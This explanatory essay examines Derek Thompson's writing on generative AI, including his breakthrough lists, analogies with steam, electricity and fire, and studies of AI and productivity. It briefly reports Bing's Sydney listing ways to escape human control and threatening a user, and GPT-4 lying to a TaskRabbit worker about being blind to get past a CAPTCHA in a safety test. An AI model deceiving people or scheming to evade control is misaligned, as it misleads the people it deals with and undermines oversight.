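# Derek Thompson's writing on generative AI in The Atlantic, 2022 to 2025

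## Why did Derek Thompson call generative AI a breakthrough in 2022?

Derek Thompson is an American journalist who spent 17 years at The Atlantic, writing mostly about economics, work and technology. He was business editor of the magazine's website, then a staff writer, and he wrote the newsletter Work in Progress, where most of his columns on artificial intelligence appeared. He hosts the podcast Plain English and wrote the book *Abundance* with Ezra Klein. In June 2025 he announced that he was leaving to write his own Substack newsletter, as Roush reported in *Thompson departing The Atlantic* (2025). Status, a newsletter on the media business, quoted him as saying he would remain a contributing writer at The Atlantic.

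Thompson had long written about automation. In "A World Without Work", a long essay for The Atlantic in 2015, he asked what would happen to Americans if machines and software gradually reduced demand for their labour. He went to Youngstown, Ohio, which had lost its steel mills in the late 1970s and much of its social life with them. He later collected his essays on automation and the future of jobs in *On Work*.

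Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, code or sound in response to a request. Developers train a large language model on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and program. Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor classify AI as general-purpose, and Thompson (2026) was still considering their argument in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

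### The Oxford ranking

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. Thompson's column "Your Creativity Won't Save Your Job From AI" came out within days and opened with a forecast made nine years earlier.

The forecast came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne. They took 702 American occupations from a government database that describes what each job demands. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they marked 70 of these by hand as automatable or not. They then picked nine traits from the database to represent what computers did badly. Some were physical, such as finger dexterity and working in cramped spaces. Others were social, such as persuasion and negotiation, and two were creative: originality and knowledge of the fine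 arts. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 hand-marked jobs and used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702. Jobs above 70 percent counted as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of American workers.

Frey and Osborne estimated that computers might be technically able to take over 47 percent of jobs, perhaps within a decade or two. They declined to guess how many jobs would actually be lost, though people often quote the figure as a prediction of job losses.

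Thompson cared more about the order of the list than about the total. Telemarketers were near the top, with a 99 percent chance. Writers, authors and fine artists, a group that includes illustrators, were at about 4 percent. When he used the same forecast in 2015, he had wondered whether it underestimated the risk to psychologists, since some patients seem to confess more freely to a computer. In 2022 he thought the jobs ranked safest were no longer safe. Image generators were turning typed descriptions into pictures, one of which had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and language models were writing passable articles. WBUR's *What AI could mean for creative professions* (2022), which summarizes a radio interview he gave on 5 December, reports his argument that people had assumed AI threatened only routine work, but the new products could mimic creativity.

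This is a better objection than it may look, because of how Frey and Osborne built the ranking. Originality was one of the nine inputs. A job that demanded a lot of it came out safe almost by construction, on the assumption that computers could not supply it. Once software could turn out something that customers accept as original, the low scores for writers and illustrators lost their basis, and no amount of refitting the model would bring it back. (The ranking had never treated all writing as safe, it should be said. Technical writers scored 89 percent.)

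The argument is weaker as a forecast about jobs. A machine that can write an article does not necessarily replace a journalist, who also finds the story, calls people and answers for mistakes. For the same reason, the 47 percent figure was not a count of layoffs. In December 2022, it was also unclear whether buyers would accept the machine's version.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied well over a million job posts on a large online freelancing platform between mid-2021 and mid-2023. They compared posts for work that ChatGPT could plausibly do with posts for work it could not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Within eight months of the release, posts for work it could plausibly do had fallen by about 21 percent relative to the other posts. Writing posts fell the most, by around 30 percent. After the new image generators appeared, posts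 for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17 percent.

The result counts further against the Oxford ranking because the comparison group included data and office management, the sort of clerical work that Frey and Osborne had rated most at risk. On this platform, clerical work held up better than writing. Thompson had the direction right. But freelance clients can switch to software overnight without dismissing anyone or breaking a contract, and eight months is a short time, so the result provides little evidence about staff writers or novelists.

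### Autocomplete or superbrain

A few days after the column, Thompson published a much more optimistic piece, *Breakthroughs of the Year* (2022), The Atlantic's first annual list of ten scientific and technical advances. He opened it with what he called the "generative-AI eruption", putting chatbots and image generators ahead of a fluid that revived the organs of dead pigs, a mouse embryo grown without sperm or egg, and a drug trial in which rectal cancer vanished in all 18 patients.

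Thompson called generative AI a breakthrough partly because rival versions appeared so quickly. His theme that year was that big inventions tend to have more than one inventor. Charles Wheatstone and Samuel Morse both produced a telegraph in 1837, and two men filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. In 2022, several generative apps arrived within a few months of each other. Though Thompson left this mostly unstated, the timing suggests that the underlying methods were probably mature and that the result was less likely to be one company's trick.

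Thompson also called generative AI a breakthrough because of its range. The new tools drew lush illustrations, answered complicated questions, and wrote encyclopaedia entries and song lyrics on request. They also wrote what he called mediocre essays in the style of well-known authors. He was impressed that one kind of software could attempt so much work previously done only by people, though he wasn't claiming that the results were good.

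He then asked what these machines were, and suggested they might be an autocomplete for everything, a second mind for creative people, a replacement for Google Search, or a disembodied superbrain that would one day destroy the world. A single system could be all four, since autocomplete roughly describes how a language model works, search is one use for it, and the superbrain is a fear about where the research leads. Thompson did not choose among them, but he predicted with more confidence that, in the short term, the tools would serve as assistants for people in creative industries.

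Thompson gave his own writing as an example. When he was stuck on a definition or a transition, he could ask the AI for a few sentences and edit them into his own voice. He wrote that the AI had "feasted on a banquet of online writing", then disclosed that he had adapted that sentence from GPT's output. He had asked GPT for an Atlantic essay on its own implications in the style of Derek Thompson. He added that such disclosures might seem pointless in a few years, because so much writing would have had help from AI.

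The demonstration is neat, but the sentence reads like Thompson, and only he can tell how much of it the model supplied. The banquet may be his or the model's. This appeals to writers who want to get unstuck, but without the disclosures, readers can't tell whose words they are reading.

Thompson explained the assistant idea more fully on the radio, in WNYC Studios' *Top 10 Science Breakthroughs of 2022* (2022). The host, Melissa Harris-Perry, who is also a professor, asked whether AI would now be writing her students' papers. Thompson told her to think of her own work instead. If she had to plan a course on the Mongol empire, the AI might produce a C+ or B- plan that she could work up into an A+. On this view, even a mediocre draft is useful if it takes less work to fix than starting from scratch. That holds for someone who knows the Mongol empire well enough to see what is wrong with the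 draft, but it may not hold for a student who doesn't.

Thompson discussed students again on television two weeks later, in PBS's *The Biggest Scientific Breakthroughs of 2022* (2022). He granted that an essay-writing chatbot sounds like a machine for plagiarism, but suggested that writing good prompts might become the next research skill, after knowing the Dewey Decimal system and then being good at Google. The Atlantic list includes a stranger version of this idea, in which people gradually become fluent in the machines' "alien tongue" and start to see the world as AI does.

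There is some tension between the column and the list, which were published the same month. In the column, AI is coming for creative workers, while in the list it helps them over a difficult paragraph. The words "in the short term" partly reconcile the two, since AI could help writers now and replace them later. But the freelance figures show that demand for writing fell within months, so who the worker is probably matters more than how much time passes. The same software that assists a well-known staff writer with an editor and a column competes with someone who writes product descriptions at a few cents a word. Thompson was generalising from the staff writer's position, though he acknowledged this by introducing his enthusiasm with the words "as a journalist".

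### "Upstream of everything"

Thompson made his most ambitious claim in the PBS interview, broadcast on 19 December. Hari Sreenivasan asked him which of the year's breakthroughs would affect people most directly. Thompson said he had no strongly confident answer, but picked AI.

Thompson reasoned that a cancer therapy can only treat cancer, while an AI sophisticated enough to write an essay could also help a vaccine researcher find new combinations of molecules, one of which might become the next cancer therapy. AI would then deserve part of the credit for whatever it helped discover, with no obvious limit to what that might include. This is why he wrote that AI "might be upstream of everything". He was arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, though he didn't use the economists' term, and he made the argument again the following year, citing steam engines and fire.

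Thompson's argument is weakest where it moves from essays to molecules. Summarizing a medical paper fluently and proposing a protein that folds properly are different tasks, which different systems performed in 2022. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could not write a school essay, and ChatGPT was no use for designing a vaccine. Thompson expected one family of methods to eventually do both. He gave no evidence for this on PBS, though he had some a year later.

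Earlier in the same interview, Thompson had explained that breakthroughs disappoint because an invention on its own does not improve anyone's life. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had just announced a fusion reaction that released more energy than the lasers had put in. Thompson was delighted, but said that nobody would light a room with it for decades.

Thompson used the solar cell as an example. Bell Labs invented the modern silicon version in 1954, and he said that powering a typical American house with those first cells would have cost $1 million to $2 million a day. The daily figure appears to be a mistake. Daryl Chapin, one of the inventors, calculated in the 1950s that an array big enough for an average house would cost about $1.4 million, which the owner would pay once. Thompson's point still holds. An observer in 1955 could fairly have called the cells useless,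 but by Thompson's figures the cost of solar power has fallen by a factor of 200 since the 1970s, and in many places it is now cheaper than oil and gas. He described the path from invention to use as an obstacle course in which the invention is only the first hurdle. For solar power, people then had to solve problems of price, reliability, transmission and regulation.

Thompson (2022), in *Why the age of American progress ended*, had argued a week earlier that invention alone cannot change the world. He had used vaccines to explain this to WNYC Studios. If you invent a vaccine in Cambridge and inoculate one person in London, you have a prototype, and eight billion people are still waiting. He saw D.A. Henderson, who ran the campaign that eradicated smallpox, as the hero of that story more than Edward Jenner, who came up with the vaccine.

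Oddly, he did not apply the same analysis to AI. ChatGPT was free at launch and anyone with a browser could use it, so it barely faced the problems of price and distribution that had held back the solar cell for half a century. Its remaining problem was reliability, as his own C+ estimate implies. But the claim that AI is upstream concerns the inventions it would help other people make, and those still face all the usual obstacles. A molecule suggested by an AI still has to go through laboratory tests, clinical trials and regulatory review.

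*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. So within four years AI had moved upstream, at least in the sense that it had become part of how a great deal of research is done.

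The researchers also asked about hypotheses waiting to be tested. About 41 percent of the scientists said this backlog had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. This is close to what Thompson said about solar cells, but applied to laboratory research. He had both parts of the argument on the same evening but never connected them.

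A longer queue isn't necessarily bad, because a laboratory with more ideas than it can test may be able to pick better ones and so discover more without running more experiments. Finding out would require counting the resulting therapies and materials, rather than the hours saved or the ideas in the backlog, and for medicines especially, that count takes years.

### The list a year later

By December 2023, Thompson had moved language models down his ranking of breakthroughs. They are third in *The Nine Breakthroughs of the Year*, which The Atlantic (2023) published on Christmas Day. Casgevy, a sickle-cell treatment and the first medicine approved in the United States that uses the gene-editing technique CRISPR, is first, and the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss are second.

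The drop came mainly from a change in the test Thompson applied and doesn't suggest much disillusion. The 2022 list was also unnumbered, and the competition was different. In 2022 he had asked readers simply to appreciate the promise of the year's achievements. This time he focused on how long it takes to turn a discovery into something people can use, and he observed that CRISPR had taken more than three decades to get from odd patterns in bacterial DNA to an approved medicine. The claim of a room-temperature superconductor, which had excited people online that summer, had lasted about 30 days. He included a warning even about Casgevy, because it cost about $2 million a patient and most people with the disease live in sub-Saharan Africa. A chatbot that the public had been using for 13 months was unlikely to come first by that standard.

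OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and Thompson repeated the company's claims that it could pass medical-licensing exams and score above the 85th percentile on the law-school admission test. Surveys suggested that most software developers were already using AI to write code faster. The tools also seemed to be "nibbling away" at freelance white-collar work, and platform data roughly support this. Yet he counted himself among those who thought the technology both a sublime accomplishment and "basically a toy for most of its users".

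The episode notes for Thompson's podcast *ChatGPT, Obesity Drugs, Exoplanet Images, and Medical Miracles* (2022), from the second week after ChatGPT's release, had already called the products toys that everybody seemed to be playing with. That description is compatible with his other evidence, because a programmer can use ChatGPT all day while a million other people ask it for a limerick. The second group will dominate any count of users, but such a count is a poor guide to what a technology is worth, particularly if its main value lies in research that most people never see.

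Thompson now had an example from scientific research. He explained the transformer, the design behind GPT, as a tool for compiling an enormous recipe book of language, which the AI consults to cook up an answer. He asked why it couldn't do the same for the language of cells. That spring, a team had reported in Science that a transformer could predict the structure of proteins down to individual atoms, and scientists told him the method could predict the shapes of millions of proteins faster than ever before. In 2022, he had taken the link between essays and molecules on trust. The protein work was still some way from producing a medicine, but it showed the same design working on both language and proteins.

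AI appears again in sixth place on the list, under the heading "Killer AI". Thompson cited reports that the Israeli army was using a system called Habsora to produce dozens of bombing targets a day in Gaza, and he described the war in Ukraine as a contest in drone engineering. It was the only one of the nine entries that he introduced with a warning about obvious and immediate moral problems.

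## What did he compare generative AI with, and how dangerous did he think it was?

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced that it would build ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it the "first day of a new race", according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Culture Wars Are Coming for ChatGPT* (2023). On Valentine's Day, the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose had a long conversation with the new chatbot, then code-named Sydney.

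Roose asked Sydney whether it had a "shadow self", Carl Jung's idea that everyone has a dark side they try to hide. Sydney wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. It then listed things it could do to escape human control, including stealing nuclear launch codes, making a new virus and getting people to argue until they killed one another. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt later described the exchange in an Atlantic article he wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and noted that Roose had goaded Sydney on.

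Thompson had Roose on his podcast the following week. In The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023), Thompson said that people had fed the whole of human culture to a machine, and now it was talking back. He found this fascinating and "kind of scary".

### Frightened by a reflection

Thompson also wrote a column about the episode, "The AI Disaster Scenario", in which he asked himself questions about the alarm over Bing. He thought the best objection was that reporters had been frightened by their own reflection.

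The objection is a good one, because a language model predicts what comes next in a text. A conversation about a computer's hidden dark side resembles a great deal of science fiction, so the most likely continuation is a computer that has one. On this account, Sydney's threats reflect Roose's questions and the stories people tell about machines, and are very little evidence of whether the software wanted anything.

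But the objection only explains where the threats came from. Microsoft was trying to sell a search assistant and had failed to keep them out of it. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* describes a system that had learned only part of what it needed to. Bing was often polite, and even ended its most threatening messages with a smiley. It often refused to discuss racist or otherwise harmful topics, but it did this badly too. One user, Seth Lazar, posted an exchange in which Bing threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to Roose. A chatbot that only produces text can do limited damage by playing a villain, but the same behavior would matter more in software that can send emails or move money, whether or not there was any real intent behind it.

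Thompson wrongly wrote in the column that Microsoft had acquired OpenAI. Microsoft had invested in the company but did not own it. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, under its own name on 14 March.

### The mine pump and the lamp

A week after that release, on 21 March 2023, Thompson published *Why All the ChatGPT Predictions Are Bogus*, in which he looked for a framework that would show generative AI's full potential and help him make predictions about it.

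Thompson contrasted a narrow description of an invention with a broad one. Someone who saw an early English steam engine in 1780 could accurately have called it a device for pumping water out of coal mines. Thompson thought this description missed the point, because the engine was also "a lever for detaching economic growth from population growth". For much of history, when a country produced more, the extra output mostly supported more people, and the average person got little richer. Thompson wrote that the broad description would have let an 18th-century writer predict the future.

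He did the same with the light bulb in Thomas Edison's laboratory in 1879. Narrowly, it replaced whale oil in lamps. (Kerosene and gas had already replaced most of the whale oil by then.) Broadly, it represented electric power on demand, for heat and for machines nobody had yet imagined. Steam and electricity are the standard examples of a general-purpose technology, though Thompson didn't use the term in the column.

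He gave GPT-4 a narrow description too, calling it an overconfident and often hallucinatory autocomplete robot. He then offered three broad descriptions of it.

Thompson sometimes saw generative AI as a minor genius. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which aspiring American lawyers take, while the previous model had scored in the 10th. It had also reached the 93rd percentile on the SAT's reading and writing test and the 88th on the law-school admission test. Some people dismissed such results, saying they could ace Advanced Placement biology too if they could look everything up. Thompson replied that GPT-4 looked nothing up, but had learned from its data beforehand and was using what passes for reasoning on new problems.

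OpenAI's bar-exam figure overstated GPT-4's performance. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), traced the figure to a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Against a July group, GPT-4 fell below the 69th percentile. Against people taking the exam for the first time, Martínez put it at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. GPT-4 still passed, and its improvement over the previous model was still large. But Thompson's remark that it already outdid most humans on many tests is only modestly true of the bar exam as a whole, and false for the essays, the part most like a lawyer's work.

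At other times he saw a Star Trek replicator for content, a machine that could write and program at great speed. He imagined a boy who loves alligators coming home in tears because of a bully at school. His parents ask for a rhyming story about a boy who overcomes his bully with the help of a magical stuffed alligator, and within minutes they have an illustrated book. (ChatGPT couldn't yet draw, so a separate program would have had to make the pictures.)

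Thompson sometimes saw generative AI as "the nuisance of the century". His evidence was a test of GPT-4 before OpenAI had added the model's final safeguards. To get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out software, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

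The lie is worrying because the model made up an excuse that suited its task. But the test is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could cause trouble on its own than Thompson suggests, because the Alignment Research Center, which ran it for OpenAI, had a researcher operate the websites for the model.

### An embryo and a fire

Having considered generative AI as a genius, a replicator and a nuisance, Thompson concluded that prediction was impossible. He compared the problem to being shown a picture of a ten-day-old embryo that looks like a tadpole, told that it is growing exponentially, and asked which species it is. It might be a frog, a dog, a woolly mammoth or a human being. "This thing is larval," he wrote of generative AI, which he thought might become anything.

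His last comparison was with fire, which people learned to control roughly a million years ago. Fire did more than make things hotter. Cooking softened food, so people took in more calories, and flames kept predators away, so they could sleep on the ground for longer. Thompson, who had reviewed James Suzman's book *Work*, argued that the extra food and sleep let humans grow larger brains over millennia. Fire also flattened cities, and in the Greek myth Prometheus suffered for stealing it from the gods. Thompson thought the people building AI were playing at Prometheus. He expected that their technology would expand our minds and that "it will burn us".

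Thompson compared generative AI with fire but did not specify what damage it might do. He mentioned safety researchers' worry that AI might one day steal money and bribe people to commit atrocities, but he raised the possibility that it might end the human race only in a parenthesis, to say that he wasn't getting into it. The comparison with fire makes this omission easy to miss. People rebuilt the cities that burned, so fire is a precedent for terrible damage that a civilisation survives. It doesn't help answer whether AI could kill everyone, which was what the most frightened people were arguing about.

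The embryo comparison is misleading in a different way. A ten-day-old mammoth embryo is already a mammoth, even if the observer can't tell yet, so the comparison implies that AI's future is already fixed and we can only wait. If that future instead depends on what companies build with AI, what governments allow and what customers will pay for, the comparison leaves out most of what anyone could do about the danger.

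### What can three successes show?

Thompson compared generative AI with steam, electric light and fire, which his readers had heard of because they succeeded. People also described the airship and the supersonic airliner in grand terms, but those did not have the same success. A writer in 1780 who expected every promising invention to drive economic growth would have been right about the steam engine and wrong about most of the others. Such a broad description looks like foresight because we now know which inventions succeeded.

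The embryo has the opposite weakness, since a claim that AI might become anything is compatible with every outcome, including a disappointing one.

Thompson could answer both complaints by saying that he offered the comparisons as reasons to distrust predictions. If almost nobody looking at a mine pump could see what mattered about it, confident forecasts about a four-month-old chatbot are probably worthless. That answer works for the embryo comparison but less well for the steam one, because he had said that the right description would have let a writer predict the future. He began the column looking for such a description, didn't find one, and still made two predictions, one about our minds and one about the burning.

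### How long steam and electricity took

The comparisons do support a forecast about timing that Thompson left out. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam added to the annual growth of British labour productivity, or output per hour worked. It added about 0.01 percentage points a year between 1760 and 1800, and about 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. The figure rose to 0.20 between 1830 and 1850, as the railways spread, and peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870.

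Crafts built these figures from two parts. More engines gave each worker more power, and he weighted that growth by the engines' share of national income. Better engines also made power cheaper, and he counted the saving as a gain in efficiency. A horsepower cost about £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4 in 1910, in constant prices. Across the roughly 9.7 million horsepower in use by the end of the period, the saving comes to about £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. He then added similar estimates for railways.

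Steam was slow to have an effect because the early engines used so much coal. Work that took 30 pounds of coal before Watt took 12.5 with his engine, five with the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century, and two with those of the early 20th century. Water wheels remained a sensible choice for decades, and steam only caught up with water as a source of power in 1830. In the journal version of the paper, Crafts (2004) put steam's greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

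Thompson's observer in 1780 would therefore have waited about seventy years to see the growth clearly. Crafts also thought it was a mistake to explain 19th-century British growth mainly by steam, because steam's contribution was never large enough to dominate. But his estimates leave out indirect benefits, which he thought might have been much larger after 1850, when better engines helped factories to cluster and steamships cut the cost of trade. Thompson's lever may still be a fair description of steam over a century and a half, but it is a poor description of what steam did for people alive in 1780.

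Thompson used fire to warn about generative AI and steam power to explain his optimism, but steam power also hurt some people and could have served as a warning too. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that real wages stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution even as output per worker rose. Mechanical spinning at first helped weavers because cheaper yarn increased demand for cloth, but the power loom later ruined them.

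Crafts dated electricity's main boost to American growth to about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, compared with a lag of about 80 years for steam after Watt's engine. Generating stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, as History News Network points out. David and Wright (*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999) found that American manufacturing output grew by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labour and capital used for about three decades, but by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

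The delay came largely from the buildings. A steam-powered factory ran on shafts and belts, and many owners just attached electric motors to them. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Then a company could build a light, single-storey factory, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the rest. But few owners would scrap a working factory to do this until power became cheaper and conditions favoured new investment. David and Wright also credited a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended, which pushed companies to use labour better.

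Even this account may overstate electricity's role. In *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2015), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer re-estimated the figures and attributed only 28 percent of the 1920s gain in manufacturing efficiency to electrical equipment, including its indirect effects. The rest came from many unrelated improvements.

AI might not take forty or eighty years. By the figures Crafts used, computers and telecoms added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Economists at the time complained that they couldn't find any effect from computers. Kishtainy infers that societies have become better at using new technologies and that AI's effect will probably arrive faster than those of steam and electricity. That seems reasonable, but computers are a single case.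 Three months earlier, Thompson himself had used the solar cell to show how far an invention is from being useful.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) asked Thompson's question in a form that evidence can help answer. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 conference, they distinguished inventions by what happens to productivity after everyone has adopted them.

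The light bulb is their example of an invention whose effect on growth runs out. It let people see what they were doing and work more safely, so output per hour rose as bulbs spread. Once every workplace had them, output per hour stayed higher but no longer grew faster than before. The electric dynamo, which turns motion into current, kept improving and led to other inventions, such as the redesigned factory, each of which raised productivity again. The compound microscope made research itself more efficient, so it could raise the growth rate for as long as the research continued.

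Thompson's bulb of 1879 is thus the economists' example of a limited invention, and what he admired about it belongs mostly to the dynamo. (They do concede that demand for lighting helped bring about central power stations.)

Baily and colleagues tested generative AI against the defining traits of a general-purpose technology, which they called a dynamo, and looked for signs that it makes research more efficient, as a microscope does. They found substantial evidence of both. The microscope is close to what Thompson meant in 2022 when he said AI might be upstream of everything. Their criteria improve on his analogies because people can check them before AI's full effects are known. Still, it is easy to call something a general-purpose technology, and David and Wright worried in 1999 that economists were identifying more of them than was historically plausible. Baily and colleagues also warned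 that the gains depend on how quickly businesses adopt the technology, and adoption has usually been slow.

### Is AI normal?

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so the word allows for enormous change. They rejected the idea of AI as something like a separate species and argued that people can and should remain in control of it as a tool.

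They distinguished inventing new AI methods from making products, and both from adoption, which is slower. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expected the economy to take decades to transform even if the models improve quickly. Like Thompson, they used the steam age as an analogy, but they drew nearly the opposite lesson. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they wrote, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

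Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Thompson on unpredictability than this suggests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that nobody could predict AI's social effects three to five years ahead. Delusions linked to flattering chatbots had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived. They summarized their thesis as the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which leaves many chances to intervene. They admitted that many readers would find this almost tautological. Someone could accept it and still doubt that the change will take decades, which is the part of their argument that events could disprove.

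In February 2026, Thompson asked whether AI was a normal technology in *America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs*, an episode of his podcast at The Ringer. In May he called an essay arguing that it is one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen about AI. He agreed that bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a dangerous early period before regulation are all normal, and cited railways, Standard Oil, farm workers and coal mining. He thought the thesis fitted much of the evidence, since American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

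Judging by the history of steam, we can learn very little from those figures about how important generative AI will be. Three and a half years after 1780, or after 1879, national statistics would have looked the same whether a new invention was going to change the world or fail.

Thompson then asked what would follow if the essay was wrong. He described the fear that AI will learn to build better AI, which will build still better AI, until it reaches superintelligence and strains economies, laws and governments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had estimated a 60 percent chance that AI would cross this self-improvement threshold by 2028. Thompson wrote that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". In 2023 he had mentioned the worst predictions only in a parenthesis, but now he treated them as half of the debate he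 wanted readers to understand.

Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that their thesis holds even if AI improves itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the software. A hospital still has to buy a smarter model, and a regulator still has to approve what it recommends. This argument is persuasive about benefits, which usually require other people's cooperation, but less reassuring about attacks. Someone using AI to break into a power grid doesn't have to rebuild anything, unlike factory owners, who took forty years to make good use of electricity because they had to rebuild their factories.

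## Did he expect AI to save time or waste it?

Thompson expected AI to both save time and waste it. In April 2023, he wrote a column called "AI Is a Waste of Time". In a passage quoted in NextDraft's *We're All Wasted*, he wrote that economists tend to imagine how a new technology will immediately add to productivity and economic output, but that it is harder to model how a technology, especially one for communication, might save and waste time at once. He had used his laptop to research and write the column, and also to put off writing it. He thought the smartphone also both saved and wasted time.

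Almost any tool with a screen fits that description, so what matters is which effect is larger, and the laptop example doesn't settle that.

In a public radio interview the following month, Thompson argued that time-wasting uses are a key part of how any technology develops, according to WBUR's *Most people use AI as a toy, even if it scares them* (2023). AI itself is a good example. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped set off the current boom, on two graphics cards made for video games. Gamers had paid for years of improvements to this kind of hardware before it proved useful for AI. Still, plenty of toys never become anything more, so an observer could infer little about ChatGPT's future from the fact that people were playing with it.

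### The housewife problem

In an interview with Hickey (2023) for *Numlock Sunday*, published the same April, Thompson explained why time-saving tools often save no time. Hickey asked him about research on housewives that he had discussed in *On Work*. Housewives worked 51 hours a week in 1920, 52 in the 1950s and 53 in the 1960s, even though refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and washing machines spread over those decades.

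Thompson answered that standards of cleanliness rose. Husbands came to expect a cleaner home, and women felt they had to match neighbors who kept spotless houses. By 1950, people could have kept a house as clean as in the 1890s in much less time, but they now expected it to be cleaner.

He expected something similar from ChatGPT. An academic who could produce a bibliography in 15 seconds instead of two weeks might work less, but might also just write a lot more bibliographies and papers. (ChatGPT often invented references in 2023, so the 15-second bibliography would have needed a good deal of checking.)

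The housewife example is weaker than he made it sound. He compared 1950 with 1890, but the figures Hickey quoted begin in 1920. American women also cut their housework sharply after the mid-1960s, as more of them took paid jobs. So the appliances probably saved time eventually, once women had more reason to use it elsewhere. A cleaner house and some of the extra papers are also worth something, so people can work the same hours and still be more productive.

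### An hour saved on a draft

Suppose a chatbot cuts the time a worker needs to draft a report from two hours to one. The worker then spends 25 minutes checking and correcting the draft, and another 20 playing with the chatbot. The net saving is 15 minutes, or about 3 percent of an eight-hour day. Someone who timed only the drafting would conclude that the worker had become twice as fast.

Calling AI a waste of time treats the checking and the shanty as the same kind of loss. The checking is new work that the tool created, so it has to be subtracted from the hour saved. The shanty is leisure, and whether it wastes time depends on what it replaced. If the worker would otherwise have spent those 20 minutes on a phone, the chatbot wasted no extra time and the net saving is 35 minutes. If the manager responds by asking for a second report, the worker saves no time, but the company gets more reports.

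The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar average saving in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Up to 90 percent of users said that chatbots saved them time on particular tasks (Salvaggio, 2025, *Generative AI's Productivity Myth*), but the average saving was only 2.8 percent of working hours, or about one hour in a standard Danish week of 37 hours.

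Chatbots also created new tasks for 8.4 percent of the workers, including teachers who had to work out whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework. A quarter of respondents spent more time on the same tasks on which they had first saved time. Salvaggio counts this against AI, but it may be the housewife effect, in which people do the task more often or to a higher standard. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation they studied.

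The 2.8 percent figure comes from workers' own estimates, and people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The AI tools in both studies are now old.

### More code than software

Programmers have since adopted more capable tools that can write and edit code with little supervision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the product.

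Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compared new users only with people who had not yet started, put the average gain from adoption at about 14 and 18 percent. Neither result was significant at the usual 5 percent level, but they think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company paid for unlimited AI tools, so most employers should probably expect smaller gains.

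The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped partly by checking less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, though that measure misses bugs nobody has noticed yet.

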